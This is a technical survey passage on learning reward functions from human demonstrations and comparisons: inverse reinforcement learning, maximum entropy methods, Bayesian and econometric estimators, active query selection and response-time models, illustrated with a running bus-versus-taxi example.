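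*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses the case where designers trust their features but not their weights. It treats the true reward as a weighted sum with unknown weights and trains the machine to do as well as possible under the worst plausible weights. In traffic control, the features might be commuting time, speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The method protects against giving these features the wrong weights, but not against leaving out another feature that matters.

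## Fitting the weights to demonstrated behaviour

A program that infers weights from demonstrations looks for weights under which the demonstrated behaviour makes sense. Too many sets of weights meet this condition, and since 2000 researchers have proposed a series of rules for choosing among them.

### A reward of zero explains everything

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the expert behaves perfectly and asked which reward functions would make that behaviour the best available. A reward that is the same everywhere, whether zero or 5, always qualifies because it makes all behaviour equally good. The search therefore needs an extra rule for choosing among the reward functions that qualify.

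They chose the reward that most sharply separates the expert's behaviour from the alternatives. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) describes this as making a single departure from the expert's policy reduce the total reward as much as possible, while keeping the rewards themselves small. The rewards need a ceiling because doubling them all would otherwise double the separation, and the search would never end. With this ceiling, the task becomes a *linear program*, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly.

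The rule gives strange results when there is little data. Suppose a traveller always takes the bus from the running example, which involves 8 more riding minutes, 6 more waiting minutes and 4 fewer dollars than the taxi. If each weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the bus has its largest lead, 18 points, with weights of +1 on riding, +1 on waiting and −1 on dollars. Those weights describe someone who likes riding and waiting. If the analyst forbids positive weights, the rule gives 0, 0 and −1, which describe a traveller who places no value on time. Both sets of weights reproduce the traveller's choice, as do the actual weights of −0.10, −0.15 and −0.50.

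Ng and Russell's last algorithm fits the weights in the realistic case where the analyst has a few recorded trajectories and doesn't know what the expert would do elsewhere. It starts with a random policy and finds weights under which the expert scores higher than that policy. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of policies the expert must outscore, and repeats. They tested their algorithms on small simulated problems, including a five-by-five grid and a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill.

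### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng kept this loop but aimed to match the expert's average feature totals instead of finding the true weights. They proved in a few lines that this is enough to perform about as well as the expert.

If the expert's average feature totals are μ_E, the machine's are μ and the true weights are w, then their average scores are w · μ_E and w · μ, which differ by w · (μ − μ_E). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this difference is at most the length of w times the length of μ − μ_E. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which means the length of w is also at most 1. So if the machine's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, its score is within ε of the expert's for any weights of length at most 1.

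For example, if a machine averages 0.3 more riding minutes and 0.4 more waiting minutes than the expert, the distance between them is 0.5. The riding and waiting weights of −0.10 and −0.15 have a length of about 0.18, so the loss can't exceed about 0.09. The actual loss is 0.03 + 0.06, which is also 0.09.

The algorithm closes the distance in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its average feature totals.
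2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Step 2, the *max-margin* step, is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to draw a line between two groups of points. Abbeel and Ng also offered a simpler *projection* step that needs no special solver. It keeps one mixture of the policies found so far and sets the new weights to the expert's totals minus the mixture's.

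Suppose the expert averages 12 riding minutes and 4 waiting minutes, while the first policy averages 20 and 10. The first guess at the weights is the expert's averages minus the policy's, (12 − 20, 4 − 10) = (−8, −6). The distance between the two sets of averages is 10. Only the direction of the guess matters for finding the best policy.

Suppose the best policy for these weights waits for an express bus and averages 7 riding minutes and 10 waiting minutes. The projection step finds the point nearest the expert on the line between (20, 10) and (7, 10), which is (12, 10). The machine can achieve this average by using the express policy on 8 days out of 13 and the first policy on the other 5. The distance to the expert falls to 6, and the new weights are (0, −6).

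Those weights mean that the mixture already has the right amount of riding and too much waiting, not that the person doesn't mind riding. The weights in this algorithm show how to correct a policy, and the method can match the expert's behaviour without recovering the expert's own weights.

When the loop stops, the machine can choose a policy at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring its average totals within ε of the expert's. A designer can also look through the policies and pick one, since for any true weights of the assumed size, at least one policy scores within ε of the expert. With k features, the designer has to examine at most k + 1 of them.

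#### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions finish after a number of rounds that grows no faster than

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)),

where γ is the discount factor and each feature lies between 0 and 1. The proof shows that every round shrinks the remaining distance by at least a fixed proportion until it reaches ε. They also showed how many recorded trajectories are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ:

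m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ).

With three features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound comes to about 2,900 trajectories. Total scores can't exceed 10, so ε = 1 is a loose tolerance. Halving it quadruples the number of trajectories. However, the bound covers the worst case, and their experiments needed far fewer.

If the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features plus some remainder, the extra loss is at most the largest remainder in any state multiplied by a factor that grows with the length of the task. The unrecorded cold at the bus stop is worth 0.05 points a minute, so a half-hour trip could lose up to 1.5 points, a third of the bus's total score.

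#### Tests with a simulated expert and a simulated car

The first experiments used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks with one feature per block. About one block in ten had a positive reward, and 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The expert was a program that followed the best policy for the hidden rewards. The max-margin and projection versions approached the expert's feature totals at similar speeds, with projection slightly faster.

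Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of demonstrations and compared their method with three simpler kinds of imitation. One copied the expert's action in places the demonstrations had covered and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule of movement for each block. The weighted-sum method came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, and needed even fewer when the program was told which blocks had any reward.

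Because the researchers built the expert, they could score each policy on the true reward, which nobody can do with a person. But they also defined that reward as a weighted sum of exactly the features they gave the program. The test shows that the algorithm works and needs few demonstrations when its assumptions hold, but it provides no evidence about whether people's preferences are weighted sums of features.

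In a second experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, from careful driving to hitting as many cars as possible. For each style, the program ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection and judged that it had captured the style. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane throughout and ignored all other traffic. This driving gave no evidence of which side lane the driver liked less, but the weights that produced the chosen policy were −0.51 for the right lane and −0.28 for the left.

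### When the expert isn't perfect

Real demonstrations are often inconsistent, which caused trouble for margin-based methods. In 2006, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich refined the margin by requiring the expert to outscore policies that behave very differently by a larger amount. As Rawat and Rust explain, this still assumes that the demonstration scores clearly higher than the alternatives under one reward function. If a driver takes one route on Monday and a different one on Tuesday for no recorded reason, no weights make both routes clearly better than everything else.

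A program that only matches the expert's feature totals also copies the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire's 2007 method allows for a mediocre expert. Vroman describes it as a game in which an opponent picks the reward that makes the learner look worst relative to the expert, and the learner picks the policy that does best against that opponent. The learner is guaranteed to do no worse than the expert and can sometimes do better.

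Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out another gap in Abbeel and Ng's method, which gives no basis for choosing among the many mixtures of policies that have the same average feature totals. An average of ten minutes of waiting a day, for example, could mean ten minutes every day, or none on most days and an hour now and then.

Their solution was to choose the distribution over paths that matches the observed totals and otherwise spreads probability as evenly as possible. The measure of evenness is *entropy*, −Σ P log P, where P is the probability of a path and the sum runs over all paths. To maximise it, introduce one multiplier for each feature total that has to match, and another to make the probabilities add up to 1. Call the feature multipliers w and the feature totals of a path f. Setting the derivative with respect to each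 P to zero gives

log P = w · f + a constant, so P = exp(w · f) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all paths. This is the logit choice rule with whole paths as the options, and the multipliers are the weights.

The same formula shows how to fit them. The log-probability of an observed path is w · f − log Z, and the derivative of log Z with respect to w is the model's own average feature totals. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is therefore

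observed feature totals − expected feature totals.

The program raises the weight of any feature that people accumulate more of than the model predicts and lowers the others, until the predicted totals match the observed ones. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the program can't get stuck at local optima that fit worse than the best weights. Once the totals match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies.

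Suppose 70% of travellers take the bus, while the model's weights predict 57%.

| | Riding (minutes) | Waiting (minutes) | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed average | 17.6 | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| Predicted average | 16.6 | 7.45 | 3.7 |
| Gradient | +1.0 | +0.75 | −0.5 |
| Starting weight | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.50 |
| Weight after fitting | −0.062 | −0.122 | −0.519 |

People wait longer than the model initially predicts, so fitting reduces the penalties on waiting and riding and increases the penalty on money. With the fitted weights, the model predicts exactly 70%. The value of riding time falls from $12 to $7.20 an hour, and the waiting multiplier rises from 1.5 to 1.95.

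That rise isn't convincing, because the data consist of a single percentage, which can't determine three weights. If the climb had started with all the weights at zero, it would have reached 70% with weights of about +0.058 on riding, +0.044 on waiting and −0.029 on dollars, which again describe a traveller who enjoys waiting at bus stops.

#### Counting paths without listing them

A road network has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination. For each junction, they sum exp(w · f) over all paths from there to the destination. The probability of each turn is the share of that sum that comes from paths starting with that turn. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each road.

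The calculation is exact when every action has a certain outcome, as is roughly true on a road map. For uncertain outcomes, the method uses an approximation that favours gambles. Suppose one route always scores −4, and another scores −2 or −6 with equal chance. The average scores are equal, but the approximation averages their exponentials, which gives more weight to the better outcome. The gamble gets 0.069 and the sure route 0.018, so the model predicts that 79% of people will gamble. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues replaced entropy over paths with *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the person's choices, not in the world. With this change, the model predicts that 50% of people will take each route.

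#### The Pittsburgh taxi drivers

In the 2008 work, the researchers recorded the positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They cut the records into about 13,000 trips and dropped roughly 30% of them as too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403.

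The road map had more than 300,000 segments. The 22 features were the miles driven for each road type, each speed level and each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left. The same weights applied to all drivers and trips. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and end.

| Model | Share of route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
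|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Max-margin planning (Ratliff and colleagues) | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Logit at each junction, likeliest route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Logit at each junction, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model did best, and Ziebart and colleagues report that its lead was statistically significant. It assigned a typical held-out route about 2.9 times the probability that the junction-by-junction model did. However, the share of distance it predicted correctly was only about one percentage point higher than its best rival's, and more than six points higher than that achieved by predicting the fastest route. The results are good evidence that taxi drivers trade speed against other features of a road, but weaker evidence that one way of fitting those trade-offs is better than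 another. Nearly half of the trips still departed from the maximum entropy model's prediction for more than a tenth of their length. Rawat and Rust report in their survey that nearly 80% of paths were predicted correctly, but the figure is a share of distance.

The features left out time of day, weather and traffic, which a taxi driver would consider. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the approach to context-dependent driving and also inferred a driver's next turn and destination partway through a trip.

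One of Ziebart and colleagues' arguments against the junction-by-junction model has a weakness. Suppose there are three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. A logit rule applied at the first junction gives the shared road 50%, so the two routes that use it get 25% each and the separate route gets 50%. Ziebart and colleagues count this as a bias because equally good routes should be equally likely, and their model gives each a third. But if the two routes differ only by a side street near the end, they are near-duplicates, like the buses in the red bus/blue bus problem, and 25–25–50 may well be closer to what drivers do.

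### Keeping track of the uncertainty

All these methods return a single answer, even when many fit the data. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping a probability for every candidate reward function. Their method starts with a *prior*, the probabilities before seeing any behaviour, and updates them using Bayes' theorem. It assumes that the expert chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(αQ*), where Q* is the total reward from taking that action and behaving perfectly afterwards, and α represents confidence in the expert's ability to choose well.

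Suppose an analyst knows the weights on riding and money but thinks the waiting weight is equally likely to be −0.10, −0.15 or −0.20. With α = 1, these values predict that the traveller will take the bus 65%, 57% or 50% of the time, respectively.

| Waiting weight | Before any data | After 7 bus trips in 10 | After 70 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 33% | 45% | 94% |
| −0.15 | 33% | 34% | 6% |
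| −0.20 | 33% | 21% | under 0.1% |

Both samples have the same share of bus trips, but ten trips barely change the analyst's opinion and a hundred nearly settle it. A method that returns only the best-fitting weight would give −0.10 for both.

Ramachandran and Amir showed that a machine with several candidate rewards should average them and follow the best policy for that average. This works because the score of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so averaging the rewards gives the same result as averaging the scores. The policy with the highest average score also has the smallest average shortfall from the best possible score under each reward.

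They also found that Ng and Russell's linear program is a special case. If the expert is perfect and the analyst knows the expert's whole policy, the program returns the most probable reward under a prior that most rewards are close to zero. The program's bias toward small, sparse rewards is therefore an assumption about what people want, not just a technical convenience.

Computing the probabilities exactly is too slow, so their sampler, PolicyWalk, moves through the space of rewards in small random steps and spends more time where the probability is higher. Each step normally requires finding the best policy for the new reward. PolicyWalk reduces this work by starting from the previous policy, since a small change in the reward seldom changes the best policy much. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) greatly reduced the computation per step by sampling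 the values of actions and computing the rewards from them. Its sampler handled larger problems than PolicyWalk could and extended the approach to continuous states.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect simulated expert. One learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their estimates were closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's, and the resulting policies lost less reward. This test is somewhat harder than one with a perfect expert, because neither simulated expert followed the choice rule that the method assumes. However, the comparison was easy to win because Ng and Russell's method assumes a perfect expert, and two simple kinds of simulated error don't represent human error well.

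The choice rule uses Q*, which assumes that the person will behave perfectly from the next step on, even though the rule also assumes that they make errors at every step. Maximum entropy methods and the economists' models avoid this inconsistency by including future randomness in the value of each action.

### The economists' method for sequences of choices

Economists call the study of sequences of choices *dynamic discrete choice*. In John Rust's model, choices appear random only because the analyst can't see everything that influences them. The analyst looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

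In Rust's *nested fixed point* algorithm, an outer loop tries a set of weights, and an inner loop uses them to calculate the value of every action in every state, including the rewards the person expects later. These values give the probability of each recorded choice, and the outer loop then adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices more probable. Rawat and Rust show that for a weighted-sum reward, the slope of the log-likelihood is again the observed feature totals minus the expected ones, so Rust's method and the causal-entropy version of Ziebart's fit the same weights under the same assumptions.

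The inner loop is slow because its computation can grow with the cube of the number of states. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to skip most of it. If the records show what people do later, the analyst can compute the expected future feature totals from those records, without solving for anyone's best plan. When the reward is a weighted sum, the analyst only has to compute these totals once and can then fit an ordinary logit model.

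Suppose some people have already waited five minutes for the bus, which will come in five more. Suppose also that, in the records, 80% of those who decide to stay board the bus, while the other 20% give up three minutes later and take a taxi. Staying then means an average of 18.4 riding minutes, 5.4 more waiting minutes and $2.80 in fares, compared with 12, 4 and $6 for taking a taxi now. With the weights from the running example, staying scores 0.75 higher.

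Hotz and Miller's method also adds a correction for the unseen reasons that will make some people switch, such as a sudden downpour. Under the logit rule, the correction is the entropy of the later choice, here 0.50. This brings the lead to 1.25 and the chance of staying to 78%, compared with 74% for someone who had to stick to their decision. The freedom to change one's mind later therefore makes waiting more attractive.

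With this shortcut, noise in the recorded frequencies carries over into the weights. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira reduced this problem in 2002 by using the fitted weights to recompute the frequencies and then fitting again. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that avoids the inner loop and runs up to a thousand times faster. They also describe a 2025 estimator by Adusumilli and Eckardt that uses a learning rule from reinforcement learning, so it doesn't need a model of how one state leads to the next.

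Most estimators that drop that model still rely on the assumption behind it, that people know the true odds of what will happen, such as how likely the bus is to come in the next minute. Someone who wrongly believes that the bus is always about to arrive will wait a long time, and the fitted weights will understate how much they mind waiting.

### Demonstrators who overlook a feature

People can also choose badly because they didn't check a relevant feature. A traveller may dislike waiting as much as ever but forget, on half of all days, to check when the bus is due. Suppose two trips are identical except that one has a 6-minute longer wait. With a waiting weight of −0.15, the traveller picks the shorter wait 71% of the time after checking and 50% of the time otherwise. The average is 61%, and an analyst who doesn't know about the lapses infers a weight of about −0.07. If the traveller always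 notices riding time, the waiting multiplier is estimated at 0.7 instead of 1.5, which wrongly implies that the traveller finds waiting more pleasant than riding.

Every method that matches the demonstrator's feature totals has this problem. A machine that books trips using the fitted weights would accept long waits that the traveller would have avoided if they had noticed them. But the lower weight may be more useful to a forecaster, as long as people keep forgetting to check.

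Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak included attention in a model of choice, which they applied to YouTube comments in 2020. Rawat and Rust's 2026 survey describes this approach as a new direction. In the model, a person first decides how closely to examine the situation, which takes effort, and then acts on what they have seen. The analyst tests whether any combination of a reward function and a cost of attention could explain the recorded choices, and if so estimates both. In the bus example, a traveller who finds checking effortful should check more often when the possible wait is an hour than when it is six minutes. A model with fixed weights and a fixed rate of lapses predicts no such change, so records with both small and large stakes could help to distinguish neglect from indifference.

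The effort of attention is another possible explanation of the logit rule. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that a person will choose with logit probabilities if the effort of acquiring information is proportional to how much it reduces their uncertainty, measured by entropy. Their result covers one-off choices. Extending it to sequences of choices means including what the person has learned so far in the state, which makes the fitting much harder.

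People can also neglect different features, such as when one driver ignores tolls and another ignores distance. A single set of weights, like the one for the 25 taxi drivers, averages over these differences. Vroman developed a method that sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups while fitting separate weights to each group. It alternates between estimating which group each trajectory probably belongs to and refitting each group's weights. The groups can show that some drivers respond to tolls and others don't, but not whether the others don't notice the tolls or don't mind paying them.

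## Fitting the weights to comparisons between options

A demonstration shows what a person did, but not what they noticed or what else they would have accepted. Comparison queries let people judge behaviour they could never produce themselves. Sadigh and colleagues give aggressive driving manoeuvres as an example, and add that people find it hard to assign a numerical reward to an action. Even people who can demonstrate a task may not want a machine to do it their way. Bıyık and Sadigh cite a study of autonomous cars as evidence that people's preferences tend to differ from their demonstrations.

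The drawback is that each answer carries very little information. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) note in *APReL*, which describes a software library for this kind of learning, that a choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit. Singling out one of a thousand equally plausible sets of weights therefore takes at least ten answers. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) used demonstrations for a rough first estimate of the weights and comparisons to refine it.

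### From answers to weights

The probability of a single answer is, as before, 1 / (1 + exp(−w · ψ)), where ψ is the chosen option's feature totals minus the other's. If each answer's noise is independent of the others, the probability of a whole set of answers is the product

L(w) = ∏ 1 / (1 + exp(−w · ψᵢ)),

with one factor for each answer i. This is the *likelihood*, and the simplest way to fit the weights is to find those that make it as large as possible. Software usually climbs its logarithm, whose gradient is

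Σ (1 − pᵢ) ψᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i under the current weights. Answers that the weights already predict confidently barely change them, while surprising answers change them a lot. The logarithm of the likelihood is concave, so the climb can't get stuck at a local optimum.

Suppose a person would pay $1 to avoid 4 minutes of waiting, but wouldn't pay $1 to avoid 3. If both answers are accurate, avoiding a minute of waiting is worth between 25 and 33 cents to them. On a graph with the waiting weight on one axis and the money weight on the other, each answer corresponds to a straight line through the origin and rules out all the weights on one side of it. Together, the two answers leave a thin wedge of possible weights. With more features, each answer still rules out one side, but the boundary is a plane or hyperplane instead of a line.

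The wedge has no outer edge, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which option is ahead. The running weights of −0.15 for waiting and −0.50 for money give this pair of answers a probability of 27%. Weights a hundred times larger give it 99%, and still larger weights raise the probability further. Maximum likelihood therefore has no finite solution unless some answers conflict or the analyst limits the size of the weights.

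The figure of 27% also shows how noisy the answers are. With the running weights, avoiding the 4 minutes adds 0.60 points and paying subtracts 0.50, so the person says yes only about 52% of the time. They refuse to pay to avoid the 3 minutes about 51% of the time. There is a 23% chance that they will pay to avoid 3 minutes but not 4, in which case the two cuts leave no possible weights. The most finely balanced questions would locate the weights most precisely if people answered without error, but people's answers to those questions are also the closest to random.

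The Bayesian approach keeps a probability for every candidate set of weights. An answer lowers the probability of candidates on the wrong side of its cut without eliminating them, so later answers can raise their probability again.

With more than a few features, there are too many candidate sets of weights to list. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, represent the belief by 1,000 sampled sets of weights, none with a length above 1. To speed up the sampling, they replace the logit probability with min(1, exp(w · ψ)), which equals 1 for every candidate on the side of the cut that agrees with the person's choice and shrinks as candidates on the other side get further from the cut.

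### Choosing the next question

Because each answer gives little information about the weights, the choice of question matters. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so most methods pick the best next question, wait for the answer and repeat. The criterion for the best question varies between methods.

Sadigh and colleagues chose questions by *volume removal*. After an answer, each candidate set of weights keeps a share of its probability equal to the chance of that answer under those weights, and the rest counts as removed. Their method picks the question that is guaranteed to remove the most probability, whichever answer the person gives. For example, an analyst might know that the money weight is −0.50 and think the waiting weight is equally likely to be −0.10, −0.15 or −0.20.

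| Question | Chance of "yes" under each waiting weight | Volume removed, at least | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the first of two identical trips? | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Pay $1 to avoid 4 minutes? | 48%, 52%, 57% | 48% | 0.005 |
| Pay $10 to avoid 40 minutes? | 27%, 73%, 95% | 35% | 0.28 |

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a question with identical options always maximises this measure, even though the answer is useless. They conclude that volume removal had worked in practice only because the maximum is hard to find, so software usually settles on another question that happens to be more informative. Even then, the options may be nearly indistinguishable. In their example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, at anything from 0 to 10 metres a second, asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

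Their replacement, *information gain*, measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights. It equals

H(answer) − average of H(answer | w),

where H is entropy in bits. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer. The second is high when the person would be unsure of the answer even knowing their own weights, and subtracting it steers the robot towards questions that the person can answer confidently. Identical options now score zero, the worst possible.

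The last two questions in the table test the same price, 25 cents a minute, so they divide the space of weights along the same line. The last question has ten times the stakes, so the answer depends more on the weights and less on the noise, and it yields nearly sixty times as much information. But this advantage exists only if the fortieth minute of waiting has the same weight as the fourth.

Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "about equal". They add a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person notices, and the chance of choosing option A over option B becomes

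1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))),

where R is the weighted sum, with the remaining probability going to "about equal". With δ = 1, the traveller choosing between the running example's bus and taxi picks the bus 33% of the time, the taxi 21% and "about equal" 45%.

They also derived a stopping rule. If each question has a drawback, such as taking up the user's time, the robot should stop as soon as no available question would provide enough information to justify that drawback. Planning several questions ahead can't change this conclusion, because information has diminishing returns.

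In simulations of four tasks, including driving and a robot arm reaching past obstacles, simulated users answered questions according to 100 random sets of weights. Choosing questions by information gain recovered the weights faster than volume removal in every task, with or without the "about equal" option. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain, especially early on.

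The methods also differ in how long the user has to wait. In the 2024 tests by Bıyık and colleagues, choosing one question at a time took 36 to 146 seconds per question, depending on the task, while choosing ten at once took 3 or 4 seconds per question. Part of the speedup came from picking questions from a ready-made set of 500,000, whereas the slower method searched all possible trajectories.

The ten most informative questions are often near-copies of one another, so a batch also needs variety. Bıyık and colleagues score a batch with a determinant. For two questions the score is s₁s₂(1 − r²), where s₁ and s₂ increase with how informative each question is and r is the similarity between the questions, from 0 to 1. A pair of duplicates therefore scores zero. Even a shortlist of 200 questions contains about 2 × 10¹⁶ batches of ten, too many to check, so the program builds the batch by repeatedly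 adding whichever question raises the score most. This method beat the simpler ways of spreading out a batch in four of five tasks, judged by how closely the direction of the estimated weights matched the true one over 60 questions.

Like Abbeel and Ng's simulated expert, these respondents have weights only because a researcher assigned them. Tests on them can't show whether a person would see the difference between two clips or still be paying attention at the sixtieth question. The simulated users in the batch tests always chose the option with the higher total, so they never made mistakes. Simulation particularly favours information gain, because that method relies on a formula for how reliably the respondent will answer, and a simulated respondent can follow the formula exactly.

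If the machine only has to behave well, it doesn't need an accurate estimate of every weight. The APReL library includes two methods for this case. With one, the machine asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories where acting on the wrong weights would lose the most reward. With the other, Thompson sampling, it keeps proposing behaviour that might be the best. Both can find a good trajectory with fewer questions, but the weights that don't affect the best behaviour stay uncertain, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to use the weights to predict choices elsewhere.

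### Cuts that allow no mistakes

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) is meant to let non-specialists build a linear reward function from a plain description of a task. The designer first reduces everyday aims to more basic ones, so that "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time", and then finds measurable features that stand for them. An algorithm picks the lowest-cost set of features that causally accounts for the rest. Comparison queries then fix the weights, again by hard cuts.

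The method tracks the region of weights that agree with every answer so far. It computes a central point of that region, chooses a plane through the point, and constructs a question whose answer will cut the region along that plane. It can always construct such a question because it uses hypothetical outcomes instead of searching a set of real trajectories. If the required feature difference is "4 more minutes, 1 fewer dollar", it presents two trips that differ by that amount. It can also scale the difference to sizes that make sense to the person.

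The number of questions grows no faster than

n log κ, where κ = nR/ε,

up to a constant factor. Here n is the number of features, R the size of the starting region and ε the acceptable error. Halving the error therefore adds only a fixed number of questions for each feature, whereas in Abbeel and Ng's bound it quadruples the number of demonstrations. Shi and Knox take both the bound and the ways of finding the centre from earlier work on optimisation.

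The bound assumes that every answer is right. When only the price of a waiting minute is unknown, the method repeatedly halves an interval. Suppose the analyst starts with a range from nothing to $1 a minute and always asks about a 10-minute wait. The first question is whether the person would pay $5 to avoid it, the next is about $2.50 or $7.50 depending on the answer, and seven answers narrow the range to less than a cent a minute. Under the logit rule, the traveller in the running example, whose true price is 30 cents a minute, gets the first question wrong 27% of the time, and a wrong answer permanently excludes the true price from the range. The chance of answering all seven correctly is under 2%. Asking about 100 minutes instead of 10 raises it only to 13%.

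Every question cuts through the middle of the remaining region, so either answer leaves part of it and the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means that a careless person's constraints are as consistent as a careful person's, and nothing in the final region reveals the mistakes. Asking some questions twice would reveal them, but the method is designed not to repeat questions. The work includes no experiments, so how well the method handles real answers is unknown. It seems best suited to respondents who answer very consistently, or to large differences between options.

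### Comparing trajectories that nobody has produced

A weighted sum depends only on feature totals, so a comparison query can use two lists of totals instead of trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use this in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* to learn rewards for tasks where trying things out is slow or dangerous, such as setting lockdown rules in a pandemic. They call their method EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification).

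In the first stage, two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, hold a structured conversation about the task and produce a short list of features written as computer code, with a plausible range for each feature's total. In the second stage, the program draws totals at random from those ranges to make imagined trajectories. Each question pairs two trajectories that differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. For example, one might have few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown, and the other more cases under looser rules. Some combinations of totals may be physically impossible.

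EARS chooses questions and fits weights differently depending on whether answers are noisy. If they are noisy, it trains ten models on the answers so far, asks about the pair on which their predictions vary most, and finally fits one set of linear weights by maximum likelihood. If answers are noise-free, it keeps every set of weights consistent with all the answers and asks about the pair on which those sets disagree most strongly.

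Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulators of a pandemic, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two hidden reward functions for each. They ranked 500 trajectories generated by the simulators by the hidden reward and by the one EARS learned, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. For comparison, they asked a language model to write a reward function directly from a description of the goals. The table covers four of the six hidden rewards.

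| Hidden reward | EARS, 2,000 noisy answers | Written from a realistic description | Written from a very detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, without a penalty for tightening rules when infections are low | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Insulin, minimising health risks | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Insulin, limiting cost and deaths | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Traffic, average speed only | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

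EARS did far better where the goal was hard to express as a formula, and slightly worse where a description was nearly enough. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and some of the averages are very uncertain. The choice of features mattered a great deal. When the program used the simulator's raw variables instead of the designed features, agreement on the two insulin rewards fell to 0.44 and 0.07.

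A simulated respondent answered all of these questions. Its answers came from a reward that the researchers had fitted to the ranking of the same 500 trajectories they used for the test, so the answers already contained information about the test. They also scaled that reward so that the respondent had an average chance of 90% of picking the better of two test trajectories, compared with the traveller's 52%. Few people would be willing to answer 2,000 questions, which would take more than five hours at ten seconds each.

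In a second experiment, a language model read the realistic description and answered the comparison queries in place of a person. Agreement rose to 0.85 and 0.89 on the two insulin rewards, where EARS did better than direct prompting, but EARS did worse than direct prompting on one of the traffic rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people can reason sensibly about trajectories that could never happen.

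### What the speed of an answer adds

Someone who refuses to pay $20 to save a minute, and someone who refuses to pay $200, give the same answer. The second probably gives it faster. Psychologists describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up noisily in the person's mind until it reaches a threshold. The average speed of the build-up, or drift, is the gap between the options' totals. If the gap is v and the thresholds are at a and −a, then

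chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)),
average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av).

The first line is the logit rule again. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that the drift-diffusion model reduces to logit when the analyst ignores response times. Setting a to 0.5 reproduces the running example.

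| Gap between the totals | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time (no gap = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 99 |
| 3 | 95% | 60 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 33 |

The choices hardly change between gaps of 3 and 6, so an analyst would need many answers to tell the two gaps apart, but the decision time falls by almost half. For small gaps, the times are nearly constant and only the choices are informative.

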